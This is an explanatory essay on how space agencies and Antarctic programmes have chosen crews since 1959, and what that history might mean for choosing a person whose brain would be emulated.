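# Astronaut and polar crew selection as a guide to choosing minds for brain emulation

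## What is an isolated and extreme setting, and why would a brain emulation need a chosen mind?

Crew selection means deciding who may join a small group that must live and work for months with little outside help. Space agencies and Antarctic programmes have done this for almost seventy years. NASA set its first psychological requirements for astronauts in 1958, according to one of its histories, *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts*.

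A much smaller and more speculative literature deals with whole brain emulation, which would mean running a copy of a particular person's mind on a computer. Nobody can do this yet. If it became possible, somebody would have to choose whom to copy, and the copy might then work for what felt like years in near solitude. Astronauts and polar scientists face loosely similar conditions, and some people who have asked whom to emulate have looked to astronaut selection for help.

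### Concordia in winter

Concordia is a French and Italian research station on the plateau of East Antarctica, 3,200 metres above sea level. In summer, planes bring scientists and fresh supplies, and up to 80 people share the base, according to the European Space Agency's *20 years in Antarctica* (2025). The agency has sent a doctor there every year for two decades. In February the visitors leave and about a dozen people stay behind, including the doctor, a cook, scientists and the technicians who keep the station running.

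*Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual winter crew as 12 to 15 people and the period without access as nine months, from mid-February to mid-November. The sun does not rise for four months of the year. The mean winter temperature is −51 °C, with extremes near −80 °C, and the thin air keeps everyone chronically short of oxygen. If something breaks or somebody falls ill, the crew have to deal with it themselves.

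ESA's *The remotest base on Earth* (2013) describes Concordia as more remote than the International Space Station. The nearest people to Concordia are some 600 km away at Vostok, a Russian base, while the space station orbits about 400 km above the ground. Astronauts can also leave the station in a docked capsule, whereas in winter no help can reach Concordia by land or air, even in an emergency.

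People nonetheless get used to it. ESA's *Say ice* (2023) quotes Sascha Freigang, the ESA doctor with the station's nineteenth winter crew, who wrote that Concordia "becomes a normal home during the winter". A stay through the months when travel in or out is nearly impossible is called a winter-over, and so is the person who does it.

### Isolated, confined and extreme

Psychologists call Concordia an isolated, confined and extreme (ICE) setting, meaning a place where a small group lives cut off from others, in little space, amid danger and with little chance of rescue. Spacecraft, submarines, underwater habitats and remote weather stations are also ICE settings.

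An isolated, confined and extreme setting causes three different strains. Nash, Leane and Norris (2022), in *It’s just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, a study of Australian Antarctic staff during the COVID-19 pandemic, describe isolation as physical separation from other people and from one’s usual social network. Confinement is restricted movement. People stay inside because it is dangerous outside, and they have little privacy and little separation between work and leisure. The environment itself is extreme, and it remains a source of stress even as the buildings get more comfortable.

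The name leaves out some important features of these settings. People there often depend on machinery to stay alive. *Exploring the Emotional Dysregulation Scale-Short Form in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* points out that they have to stay vigilant, that they cannot put off even routine tasks, and that their mistakes may have severe consequences. *Voices from the ice*, a 2025 study of a Latin American expedition, includes forced cohabitation with a small and unchanging group among the defining conditions. People who quarrel may have to keep living together for months.

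ICE settings can also benefit people. Nash and colleagues point to a substantial literature on the benefits of Antarctic work, such as higher self-esteem and a sense of achievement, and many staff return repeatedly. They also cite the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and G. Daniel Steel for the view that how people experience such a place matters more than its objective conditions. This is encouraging for selectors, because selection would be pointless if everyone reacted to a polar winter in the same way.

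Space agencies are interested in Antarctica because they cannot study many crews in deep space. They use analogues, which are settings on Earth that reproduce some of the conditions of spaceflight. Several are purpose-built habitats, such as NASA's HERA in Houston, where volunteers live through a simulated mission. Cantisani and colleagues note two weaknesses of these habitats, that missions typically last between two weeks and three months and that help can get in during an emergency. An Antarctic station in winter has neither weakness, so researchers use it despite the cold and the tiny samples.

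Being unable to leave matters because a person who can quit can escape almost everything else on the list. *Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments* (Amira, Bressler and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at a sleep laboratory in Boston in which volunteers spend up to three months in a single hospital room with no clock, no daylight and little contact with family. The volunteers are isolated and confined, but they may walk out at any moment, which the paper identifies as the significant difference between them and a crew in Antarctica or in space.

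### Two questions for a selector

An unsuitable crew member may have to stay for most of a year, so the organisations that run these places try to identify such people beforehand. They use two kinds of method, and Amira and colleagues, whose laboratory borrowed both from crew selection, give examples of each.

Select-out means screening out candidates with a mental disorder or another disqualifying trait. The Boston studies exclude applicants with a history of bipolar disorder, whatever their other strengths. Select-in means choosing, from those who pass the screening, the candidates whose traits are thought to predict good performance. The Boston psychologists look for people who have fitted their own wants to the demands of school or work, and who can keep themselves occupied with interests and hobbies.

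Select-out can be quite imprecise. The Boston laboratory also turns away healthy applicants if a parent, sibling or child has had a major psychiatric disorder, reasoning that this raises the applicant's own risk from 1–5 per cent to 10–15 per cent. On those figures, at least 85 of every 100 people rejected under the rule would never have had such a disorder. The laboratory accepts these rejections because volunteers are fairly plentiful and a breakdown is serious. An organisation with only a handful of qualified candidates might well decide differently.

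NASA's system has the same two parts. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability*, by Holland, Galarza and colleagues, describes a phase that immediately disqualifies candidates who miss the baseline psychiatric requirements, followed by a phase of selecting in. The NASA psychologists Picano and Holland (2024) explain in *Behavioral health and Performance* why the agency needs both. Some people have no psychiatric disorder but are still "unsuited" because they lack a skill the work demands or have a trait that would endanger the crew's cohesion or the flight's safety.

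A selector therefore has to judge separately who will break down and who will do well. Whether someone will break down is close to a yes-or-no question, and the answer is nearly always no in an applicant pool full of test pilots, doctors and engineers. Beven, Holland and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Components of NASA’s 2017 Astronaut Selection*, give NASA’s historical rate of psychiatric disqualification as 2 per cent. If 98 of every 100 people assessed pass, psychiatric screening can do very little to rank them, so selectors have to rank them on matters of degree, such as teamwork, self-regulation and living in a small group.

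The two are also hard to check for different reasons. Somebody whom psychiatrists reject never flies, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was right. When psychologists rate somebody as an excellent prospect, the crew eventually finds out whether the rating was right, but only if someone has defined good performance and recorded it.

### Emulating a chosen person

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe whole brain emulation as building a computer model that reproduces the causes and effects inside a brain, at whatever level of biological detail the builders choose. They contrast this with simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out,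 it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The question of whose mind to choose arises when a model is detailed enough to think and act as one particular person would.

To build a brain emulation, scientists would record the activity of living brains, map a brain's wiring down to the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other), and fit a model to both sets of data. Present mapping methods destroy the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically after death and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick.

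The template is the person whose brain is scanned. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) prefer the term "mind donor" in *Uploading Brain into Computer*. They assume that the emulation would start with the donor's memories, personality and values, then diverge from the donor as it had its own experiences. If so, choosing the template would determine at least the starting point of the emulation's character. This is a strong assumption, because a model could meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of an emulation and still be a poor likeness. They treat faithfulness as something researchers would have to measure separately.

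An emulation could run faster than a brain. Its speed-up is how many times faster it runs, so at a speed-up of 100, a day outside is 100 days of subjective time. Its operators could also copy it. Feygin and colleagues picture many copies of one person working on the same problem at high speed, with no need for lunch breaks or naps. Any flaw in the template would presumably appear in every copy.

Some people want to emulate researchers in particular, mainly for speed. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a dialogue about a plan by a researcher known as davidad, with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart among the other participants. The host argues roughly that artificial intelligence may advance faster than alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One could try to slow AI down or make alignment researchers more productive. Emulating the researchers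 and running them faster would be another option. OpenAI had proposed to automate alignment research with AI systems, but the host thinks it plausible that a mind of human origin would come with a better guarantee of good conduct than a large language model.

That guarantee can only be as good as the human it comes from, so the choice of template matters. One participant says that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise when something is seriously wrong with one. If that knowledge carried over to emulations, so would a century of psychology, including research on crew selection. The same participant also worries that an emulation might be merely “humanish”, looking and behaving like a person but working differently. Knowledge of how people behave would then be a misleading guide to how the emulation will behave.

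All this remains hypothetical, because no one has emulated a human brain. In September 2026, after a craze for online demonstrations built on a wiring map of the fruit fly, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that “we have not uploaded flies” either.

Feygin and colleagues asked whom to emulate first and looked for precedents in how countries choose presidents and judges, how geneticists chose the DNA donors for the Human Genome Project, and how NASA chose astronauts for Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people into space. They concluded that the selection would resemble Mercury's because they think the first emulation should be a competent researcher. From NASA's early practice they took the insistence on volunteers, a long training period in which staff get to know the candidates, and the idea of age limits. Their criteria can be divided into select-out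 (no antisocial personality disorder, no schizophrenia, no convictions for violent crime) and select-in (friendly, compassionate, well disposed towards humanity). They do not examine whether NASA's way of choosing people worked.

### How far the comparison can go

Crew selection is a reasonable place to look for guidance because it is one of the few records of institutions choosing minds for isolation and then observing how they fared. How far does it apply to choosing a template for emulation?

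Part of the answer comes from measurement. Psychologists have compared candidates' test results with the ratings that commanders and crewmates later gave them. Doctors have recorded who fell ill. Researchers have followed whole crews through a winter, recently using wearable sensors in one case at Concordia. The samples are small and the measures often crude, but the data come from real people who could not leave.

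The rest is reasoning by analogy, because no emulation exists whose conduct could be compared with its template's test results. Each step from crew member to emulated mind therefore needs its own argument. Suppose a high resilience score did predict a good winter in Antarctica. It would apply to an emulation only if the emulation reacted to hardship as its template would and faced the kinds of hardship that wear people down at a polar station. Even if the copy were perfect, the score might predict nothing if the copy's circumstances were very unlike a winter at Concordia.

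## How have space agencies chosen astronauts since 1959?

Feygin and colleagues expected that the first person to be emulated would be chosen much as the Mercury astronauts were. Mercury is an unusual precedent because NASA's psychologists had more say in it than in any astronaut selection of the following 25 years. The agency used both select-out and select-in methods at first, let most of this work lapse, and began rebuilding it in the late 1980s.

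### Project Mercury

NASA first considered a wide range of recruits, including balloonists, submariners, deep-sea divers, mountain climbers and polar explorers, according to Akins's 1979 report for the agency, *Issues in Selection and Training for Long Duration Space Flight*. President Eisenhower then decided on military test pilots. As NASA's *65 Years Ago* explains, this saved time, because the government already had their records and had cleared them for secret work. Candidates had to be under 40 and under 5 feet 11 inches tall, with a degree, a test pilot school qualification and 1,500 hours of jet flying.

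In January 1959 NASA's staff reviewed the records of 508 test pilots and found 110 who met these standards. According to NASA's *Project Mercury Overview*, they split the 110 into three groups and called the first two, 69 men, to Washington for briefings. So many volunteered that NASA never called the 41 qualified pilots in the third group. Six of the 69 had grown too tall. Others declined or were eliminated after written tests, interviews and medical reviews. NASA invited 36 to the next stage, and 32 accepted.

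The 32 each spent about a week at the Lovelace Clinic in Albuquerque, where doctors ran more than 30 laboratory tests and eliminated one man. The remaining 31 went to the Wright Air Development Center in Dayton, Ohio, for a week of stress tests. They sat through heat, vibration and loud noise, put their feet in ice water, and blew up balloons until they were exhausted. Robert Voas, a psychologist on the selection committee, said that the Lovelace tests had established the men's general health, while the Wright tests were meant to show how they responded to the kinds of stress a mission might bring.

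Two psychologists lived with the candidates throughout that week, and psychiatrists interviewed them continually. The men took 13 tests of personality and motivation and about a dozen more of intellect and aptitude. In one personality test, each man wrote 20 answers to the question "Who am I?" and ranked them by importance. The psychologists used the list to assess how he saw himself and his place among other people. Each man also had to name the member of his small test group he liked best, the one he would take on a two-man mission, and the one he would send in his place. One candidate complained about how intrusive the assessment was.

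The selectors looked for desirable traits (select-in) as well as screening out unsuitable candidates (select-out). Vakoch (2011), in *Psychology of Space Exploration*, a NASA history volume, lists the personal qualities they wanted, including tolerance of stress, emotional maturity and the ability to work with others. *Psychiatric Research in Space Medicine* concluded that the best qualification for a space crew member was "a sound ego".

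The Mercury tests hardly separated the men. Eighteen of the 31 had no medical reservations against them, and Charles Donlan, the engineer who led the selection, found that too few had dropped out for the results to decide the choice. He and his colleagues relied instead on technical qualifications and interviews. "We looked for real men and valuable experience," Donlan said. They had meant to choose six but could not get the list below seven, so they took seven. NASA's own account describes the selection tests as largely "tests of tests", run partly to learn what makes a good astronaut. One caution in using Mercury as a model for choosing a mind is that engineers made the final choice, from a group that the doctors and psychologists could barely rank.

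### The ban on performance data

Selection tests are worthwhile only if somebody later checks the results against how the astronauts performed. After five Mercury flights without serious lapses in performance, NASA officials decided they no longer needed such exhaustive testing. By the end of 1962 they had forbidden research teams to collect data on how astronauts did their jobs. Vakoch reports that they also confiscated the psychiatric and psychological data from Mercury and told the researchers they could publish nothing beyond what had appeared in an obscure interim report.

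The ban made it impossible to validate the selection tests. To find a test's predictive validity, a psychologist checks whether people who scored higher at selection tended to do better on a criterion, meaning some measure of later performance such as a commander's rating. NASA could collect selection scores, but it had barred collecting criterion data, so nobody could tell whether a test identified excellent astronauts or picked them at random.

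Seven astronauts would have been too few to show whether test scores predicted later ratings. With seven people, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and few if any personality tests predict anything that well. But NASA's 1978 space shuttle class had 35 members, enough for a correlation of about 0.33 to be significant. If NASA had kept scores and ratings from the start, it might have had a usable sample by around 1980.

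Why NASA did this is not entirely clear. Some people worried about confidentiality, or feared that comparisons between astronauts would hurt morale. Patricia Santy, a psychiatrist and NASA flight surgeon who later wrote a history of astronaut selection, thought the agency feared it would be harmed if information about its astronauts' psychological state got out. The astronauts also had reason to keep researchers away, since a study's findings might keep them off a flight and were unlikely to get them onto one. As Vakoch points out, managers could save time and money by trusting that astronauts had "the right stuff" and designing missions without consulting experts on behaviour.

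### Two psychiatrists and no shared criteria

Meanwhile, the job became more varied. NASA recruited scientists in the mid-1960s, and outside scientific bodies judged their professional qualifications. Akins noted that the scientists differed strikingly from the pilots in personality and attitudes, and he wondered whether the two groups needed separate psychological criteria. He also objected that NASA's criteria had focused almost entirely on individuals, as if effective people would automatically make an effective team.

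NASA did little about either point. From the two-man Gemini flights of the mid-1960s until well into the shuttle years, psychologists and psychiatrists played a minimal part in selection. In 1983 two specialists describing the system wrote that it involved no psychological testing. Two psychiatrists interviewed each candidate separately, looking for conditions such as personality disorders, disabling phobias, substance abuse and fear of flying. They judged only whether each candidate met a minimum standard and no longer tried to identify the best.

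The psychiatrists did not share a definition of that minimum. According to Vakoch's summary of Santy's research, they did not work together, used no standard interview, applied their own subjective criteria and kept no detailed records.

This was also when women first had a real chance of becoming astronauts. Around 1960, the Lovelace Clinic had given 25 women pilots the same physical examination as the Mercury candidates, and 13 had passed, but the project ended when NASA did not sponsor the next round of tests. NASA chose its first women astronauts in January 1978. Santy found that one of the two psychiatrists NASA used between 1977 and 1985 disqualified 40.7 per cent of the female candidates and 7.5 per cent of the male ones.

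A woman was thus more than five times as likely as a man to fail with him. He didn't document his reasons, so although bias is the obvious suspicion, nobody can now establish whether he was prejudiced, followed some private rule that happened to count against women, or saw something real. Even his figure for men looks high, at nearly four times NASA's historical rate of 2 per cent, although the two figures may not count quite the same thing. Vakoch fairly adds that without validation studies there is no evidence that the psychiatrists did a poor job, but there is also none that they did a good one. However good his judgement was, it is hard to defend a system that lets one interviewer turn away two women in five without writing down why.

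### The structured interview

Santy and the psychologist Al Holland led the reform. In 1988 NASA set up a behavioural research laboratory with Santy as director and Holland as deputy, and a working group of psychiatrists and psychologists rewrote the agency's psychiatric standards. They based these on the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which lists the criteria for diagnosing each disorder.

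They also replaced the free-form interview with a largely structured one, in which the interviewer works through set topics and judges the answers against published criteria. Faulk, Santy and colleagues (1992), in *Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications*, tried it on 106 applicants who had passed the initial screening. It went in three steps:

1. The interviewer let the applicant talk freely about his or her life and history.
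2. The interviewer went through an existing set of questions about mental illness over the whole lifetime. NASA had extended it to cover every disqualifying disorder on the manual's Axis 1, which held clinical conditions such as depression.
3. The interviewer used a second existing set of questions, also modified, to look for the personality disorders on Axis 2.

Nine of the 106 applicants, or 8.5 per cent, met the criteria for a diagnosis. Only two of the disorders found were disqualifying, so a diagnosis did not automatically end an application. The count included a "V code", the diagnostic manual's label for a difficulty that may need attention but is not a mental disorder.

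Applicants for this job have good reason to hide their symptoms. To check whether the interviews were revealing symptoms anyway, the researchers also looked at "near" diagnoses, where an applicant admitted to at least half of the listed criteria. They took these admissions as a sign that people were talking honestly. The admissions are reasonable evidence that some applicants were, but they cannot show how many others hid their symptoms successfully. It is more certain that the interviews improved accountability, because when two psychiatrists ask the same questions and apply the same criteria, somebody can compare their decisions and trace a lopsided rejection rate to particular diagnoses.

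### Turning a mission into a list of skills

Work on select-in resumed in 1989. By then, researchers could get at least some ratings of working astronauts. *Validation of Astronaut Psychological “Select-In” Criteria* (Rose, Helmreich and colleagues, 1992) compared astronauts' scores on a personality questionnaire with their ratings from peers and supervisors. Selectors still had to decide which qualities to look for, since shuttle flights lasted a week or two and NASA was about to send people to a space station for months.

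Industrial psychologists begin selection with a job analysis. They work out what a job demands, ask people who know the job which skills matter most for meeting those demands, and then choose tests to measure those skills. For *Critical Astronaut Proficiencies Required for Long-Duration Space Flight*, Galarza and Holland (1999) used research and experience from space and analogue settings to write questionnaires. Experts in long-duration missions then rated how critical each non-technical demand and each astronaut skill was. Several skills differed in importance between long and short missions, and those for teamwork and group living in particular mattered more on long ones.

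The next task was to connect tests to the critical skills. A companion paper, *Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions* (Galarza and Holland, 1999), reported that several scores from personality tests and life-history questions were related to experts' and interviewers' ratings of those skills. *Psychological Selection of NASA Astronauts for International Space Station Missions* (Galarza, 1999) calls this content and construct validation. Content validation checks whether a test covers what the job requires, and construct validation checks whether its scores agree with other measures of the same quality. Both are worth doing, but a test could pass both and still fail to predict how anyone behaves in orbit.

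Three decades after Mercury, Galarza and Holland had a much better account of what to look for in astronauts, but they still could not check it properly. Vakoch writes that NASA still prohibited them from obtaining ratings of performance in training or on the job, and that this "effectively killed" any attempt to follow selected astronauts over time.

NASA repeated the exercise in 2014 with missions to an asteroid or Mars in mind. For *Identifying the “Right Stuff”*, Barrett, Holland and Vessey described four types of mission to a panel of veteran astronauts, who listed what a person would need to succeed on each. The researchers grouped these characteristics into competencies, then interviewed 23 astronauts and three behavioural specialists for about an hour and a half each. That gave them 18 competencies, each with a description of the behaviour it involved. Finally, they surveyed 28 experts.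 The 15 who replied rated each competency from 0 to 100 for each type of mission, and said whether a recruit had to have it already or could learn it on the job.

The average ratings appear in a NASA review of the evidence on teams, *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination* (Landon, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022). The table compares ratings for the shortest and longest types of mission on seven of the 18 competencies.

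| Competency | Up to 6 months in low Earth orbit (rank) | 1 to 3 years in deep space (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 82.3 (1) | 91.5 (6) |
| Self-care | 79.1 (4) | 95.1 (1) |
| Following others when the situation requires it | 78.6 (6) | 83.3 (15) |
| Technical skill | 75.8 (7) | 94.2 (2) |
| Small-group living | 71.1 (13) | 94.1 (3) |
| Working autonomously | 69.3 (15) | 89.6 (8) |
| Emotional independence | 60.2 (18) | 86.0 (11) |

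Almost every competency scores higher for harder missions, so changes in rank are more informative than changes in score. Small-group living rises from thirteenth place to third. Emotional independence ranks last for a stay on the space station but gains more points than any other competency. Scores rise most overall, by about ten points, when the spacecraft gets smaller and messages to Earth start to take minutes to arrive.

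These are still the opinions of only 15 people. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever held the jobs they analysed. Most of the people they consulted were successful astronauts, who may know more about what helped them than about what would have made somebody else fail.

### NASA's process today

NASA publishes little about its psychological tests, partly to stop applicants from rehearsing, but the general outline is public. In the 2009 round it received 3,535 applications. According to *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009*, NASA invited 123 people to the Johnson Space Center in Houston for a first interview with the selection board, a medical review and psychological testing. It asked 48 of them back for medical tests, further behavioural assessments and a second interview, and chose nine.

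On those figures, the psychologists met only about 3.5 per cent of the applicants. The rest had left the selection process before anyone tested their personalities, so the psychologists choose only among people whom others have already picked for their careers and qualifications.

In 2014, psychologists on the selection panel described the later stages to Live Science for *The Right (Mental) Stuff*. Applicants go through a psychiatric interview, suitability assessments, and field exercises that simulate some of the challenges of spaceflight. Jamie Barrett, one of the psychologists, said they wanted somebody resilient and easygoing who would make a "good neighbor". An existing psychiatric disorder would probably rule a person out, and marital problems could count against an applicant. Anyone who failed could apply again.

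NASA has also begun to watch applicants working together, which partly answers Akins's old complaint. It tried a team simulation in 2009 and 2013, and Landon and colleagues report that selectors in 2013 used an observation tool developed from teamwork research. The experts in the 2014 survey said that candidates need at least a minimum of teamwork ability to be chosen, even though astronauts get training in it.

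NASA chose its most recent class, ten people from more than 8,000 applicants, in 2025 (NASA, 2025). The class has six women and four men (collectSPACE, *NASA names 24th astronaut class to train for future Artemis missions*, 2025). They include military test pilots, engineers, a physician and a scientist, and they must complete nearly two years of training before they can fly.

The long wait is a problem for selectors as well as astronauts, because even an accurate assessment of a candidate may be out of date by launch. Kelley Slack, another member of the 2014 panel, told Live Science that ten years can pass between selection and a first flight, and that the job an astronaut ends up with is probably not the one the panel had in mind.

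### Europe, Japan and Russia

The European Space Agency (ESA) chose among applicants from many countries, so it worried whether its tests were fair to all of them. It funded a study, *Results of the ESA Study on Psychological Selection of Astronaut Candidates* (Goeters and Fassbender, 1992), that tried a large set of personality tests on 97 ESA scientists and engineers similar to likely applicants in age and education. Nationality on its own made no significant difference to the questionnaire scores analysed for this, but on two questionnaires written by native English speakers, more than half of the scales gave different results depending on how well people knew English. The researchers wanted the questions rewritten before ESA used them.

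They also had people solve problems in groups while observers rated several aspects of their behaviour. The ratings agreed so closely that they amounted to a single judgement of whether someone had behaved well or badly. Selectors who rate candidates on a dozen traits may therefore be recording only one impression. Some questionnaire scores did correlate with how people behaved in the group at least a day later, which is encouraging but doesn't show that questionnaires can predict behaviour over six months.

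ESA adopted the approach almost at once. *Psychological Evaluation of European Astronaut Applicants*, by Fassbender and Goeters, describes the agency's 1991 selection, which sought ten astronauts. National agencies first narrowed the field. The remaining 59 people then took tests of mental and motor skills, filled in personality questionnaires and were interviewed. Each received about 50 scores.

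The agency still separates select-in from select-out. Kim (2024), in *Astronaut Selection and Potential Risk Management*, describes a psychological evaluation for select-in and a psychiatric one for select-out. In the 2008–09 selection, according to Landon and colleagues, ESA used surveys, interviews and group tasks to judge skills such as communication, dealing with other cultures, and switching between leading and following. About 23,000 people applied in 2021–22, when ESA sought five astronauts and twelve reserves and opened the competition to people with physical disabilities.

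Japan has gone furthest in observing candidates under realistic conditions. In 1991 its space agency filled two places using fairly conventional intelligence and personality tests, medical examinations and interviews. By the 2010s it was keeping applicants in an isolation facility for a week and assessing how they worked as a team. Landon and colleagues present this as a response to researchers' calls for tests that imitate the conditions of long missions.

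The week lets selectors see how a person treats others after several days in close quarters, while an interview would give them only the person's own account. But the candidates know that they are being observed and that the week will end. Almost anyone might manage to be pleasant for seven days with a place in space at stake, so the week is probably better at exposing poor prospects than at ranking good ones. Slack said that NASA's psychologists sometimes looked "with envy" at methods that partner agencies could use and they could not, but she would not say which.

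In Russia several organisations chose cosmonauts for different jobs. Kim lists the air force; the spacecraft manufacturer Energia, which handled civilian cosmonauts; and the Institute for Medical and Biological Problems, which handled doctors. In 2009 the government transferred responsibility from the air force to the civilian space agency. The Soviet programme became interested in psychology before NASA did, because it was already running long missions in the 1970s. NASA caught up only in the 1990s, when its astronauts had difficulties aboard the Russian station Mir. But the Russians have not solved the criterion problem either. Landon and colleagues note that the Russians have long collected personality data on cosmonauts but have not connected it to performance in a way that would let selectors set a required score. This may be because there are too few cosmonauts or because the performance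 data are poor.

The agencies have been moving towards common standards. *Behavioral Markers to Assess During Selection for Active and Non-Active Astronauts* (Baxley and Picano, 2024) describes how a working group from NASA, ESA and the Canadian and Japanese agencies, but not Russia's, decided which behaviours selectors must assess. Each agency rated the behaviours separately, and the group then discussed the differences until everyone agreed. The group considered stress management and the ability to live and work in a small group important for everyone on any flight, including private passengers with no hazardous duties. Situational awareness, decision-making and handling conflict became more important on flights of over two weeks. The agreement is useful to agencies that share a space station, but like the job analyses, it is based on what experienced people believe.

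### Checks after selection

For most of its history, NASA assessed astronauts' psychology at selection but had no regular programme for reassessing it. That changed after February 2007, when police in Florida arrested Lisa Nowak, an astronaut accused of attacking another NASA employee. She had flown on the shuttle seven months earlier. NASA ordered two reviews, one by the Johnson Space Center and a broader one by outside experts, according to its *Astronaut Health Reviews* (2007).

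NASA said at the time that it had followed the medical guidelines for ordinary aviation, which mostly omit periodic psychological testing and rely on flight surgeons to notice problems. The flight surgeons had not noticed any in this case, and NASA Watch quotes a finding from the reviews that the astronaut's medical and behavioural records showed no sign of a problem.

The outside committee doubted that better screening would have helped. In a passage that NASA quoted with approval, it wrote that neither initial screening nor repeated evaluation can predict a "disorder of conduct" or an "act of passion". They can, however, identify people at increased risk, so that somebody can step in early. This aim is more modest than forecasting behaviour ten years ahead, and more plausible, because it relies on seeing the person again.

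NASA agreed to give every astronaut eligible to fly an annual behavioural health evaluation and to write a code of conduct. The NASA Office of Inspector General later found that the agency had acted on all three of the Johnson review's recommendations and on 28 of the outside committee's 30. In March 2009, the Johnson Space Center issued new guidance that added a 30-minute behavioural health assessment to each astronaut's yearly medical examination.

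## How do Antarctic programmes choose winter crews?

The US Navy began checking its selection methods against performance at about the time NASA forbade its researchers to do so. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research effort for which several countries built Antarctic stations, psychologists gave questionnaires to American wintering groups and collected ratings from supervisors and crewmates. According to *A Review of Psychological Studies in the U. S. Antarctic Programme* (1988), the Navy began a fuller programme in 1962 to develop criteria for choosing crews. Because the Navy sent new crews every year, psychologists could assess people before they left and later find out how they had performed.

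### The Navy's volunteers

The Navy supplied and maintained the American stations, five of which stayed open all year by the mid-1960s. McMurdo, the largest, had around 250 people in winter and was much like an ordinary base, with a chaplain and an officers' club. The other four each had about 8 to 30 sailors and civilian scientists, usually with only one person in each trade.

Each year the Navy asked all its ships and bases for volunteers from more than 25 trades, according to *Selection for Antarctic Service* (Gunderson, 1966), a report from the Navy's neuropsychiatric research unit. Applicants needed a recommendation from their commanding officer, good health, two years left to serve, and no history of debt or trouble at home. They were above the Navy average in intelligence, education and past performance. About 1,500 men applied for the 1965 season.

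Each candidate filled in questionnaires about his life, motives, values and personality. A psychologist and a psychiatrist then interviewed him separately. The psychologist asked mainly about his past, including how he had got on at school, in his marriage and in the service, and how he had dealt with a death in the family. The psychiatrist concentrated on his present state of mind and his reasons for wanting to go. Gunderson's example of a worrying case is a young petty officer who volunteers while his wife is pregnant and emotionally dependent on him. The two examiners rated each candidate independently, then agreed on a joint rating and recommendation.

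Selectors first tried to select out, or reject, the few men with a serious disorder. Gunderson thought it obvious that nobody should go who showed paranoid symptoms, much anxiety, open hostility or "homosexual tendencies", a list that mixes real warning signs with a prejudice of the time. The harder task was to select in, which meant ranking the healthy men in each trade by how well they would live and work in a small group.

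*Adaptation to Extreme Environments*, a companion report by Gunderson (1966), describes a psychiatric interview of about half an hour, conducted by examiners who had never been to Antarctica and had heard nothing about how their earlier choices turned out. Gunderson compared the ratings of 35 pairs of examiners, who saw more than 700 candidates in total. In 15 of the pairs, the examiners agreed more about a candidate's overall effectiveness than about his specific traits. Their ratings of overall effectiveness correlated above 0.50, but their ratings of specific traits correlated only 0.30 on average.

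At first the psychologists relied on the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Gunderson concluded that it was of little or no use for choosing winter crews, and they switched to interviews.

### Three parts of good adjustment

The researchers also needed a way to judge how well each person had done over the winter, and they decided to ask the people who had been there. Breakdowns were too rare to be a useful measure, they could not compare a cook's output with a seismologist's, and no outside observer could spend the winter watching.

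At seven small stations, the two leaders ranked everyone in the order in which they would choose them for another Antarctic winter, and crewmates said whom they would want to go back with. The leaders' and crewmates' verdicts correlated at 0.63 on average, which is fairly good for untrained raters. The leaders also rated each man on 21 traits. The researchers kept 11 of these, added the crewmates' choices of friends, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for ratings that tend to rise and fall together. They found three pairs:

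- **Emotional stability** combined emotional control with acceptance of authority.
- **Task motivation** combined industriousness with the drive to achieve.
- **Social compatibility** combined the leaders' ratings of likability with the crewmates' choices of friends.

The researchers had expected the first two pairs to matter, but had not fully appreciated the third, social compatibility, until they saw the data. Together the three pairs accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in the overall rankings. Without social compatibility, the figure fell to 56 per cent.

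Those figures are high partly because the same people supplied both the trait ratings and the overall rankings. They show what leaders and crewmates valued in a companion, which isn't quite the same as how well he did his job. Counting acceptance of authority as part of emotional stability is also a little odd, and a civilian expedition might not have done so. Gunderson warned that the leaders' values influenced the ratings.

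The researchers then scored men in eight more station groups over two years. Two leaders at each station rated every man on the relevant traits, and crewmates named the men who best fitted similar descriptions. Because the groups ranged from 12 to 35 men, the researchers converted each man's rank within his station to a common scale. Leaders and crewmates agreed moderately on each of the three parts, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.64.

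In the second year, however, the leaders' scores for emotional stability and social compatibility correlated at 0.78, about as high as the reliability of the scores allowed. The leaders were barely distinguishing a steady man from a likeable one, much as the observers in ESA's group exercises had recorded a single general impression. The three-part scheme sensibly describes what people want from somebody they must spend a winter with, but a programme that uses it should collect ratings from more than one kind of rater.

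### Procedures today

Antarctic programmes all examine candidates' health. They differ more in how far they involve psychologists and whether they watch candidates in groups.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) now manages the US programme. Its current health policy (NSF, 2024) replaced the earlier psychological assessments with a review of each candidate's mental health records. Reviewers refer a candidate to a mental health professional only if the records meet certain criteria. People due to winter at the South Pole also attend team building before they leave. NSF prefers the whole crew to attend together, but accepts that some members will already be working in Antarctica. If a recruit's behaviour causes concern during hiring or team building, the contractor that employs most of the support staff must discuss the outcome after the season. This restores a little of the follow-up that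 the Navy did.

The US Antarctic Program screens candidates mostly through paperwork. According to NSF's *The U.S. Antarctic Program Physical Qualification process*, candidates have the required tests done and send in the results, which a physician and a dentist review for the University of Texas Medical Branch. NSF's *Office of Polar Programs Physical Qualification (PQ) Guidelines* (2024) disqualify anyone who in the past ten years has had a psychotic episode, a psychiatric hospital stay, an emergency visit for a psychiatric condition, or suicidal thoughts. Someone in treatment may be able to go if they have been stable for a year and their clinician supports it, knowing that there is almost no chance of medical evacuation in winter.

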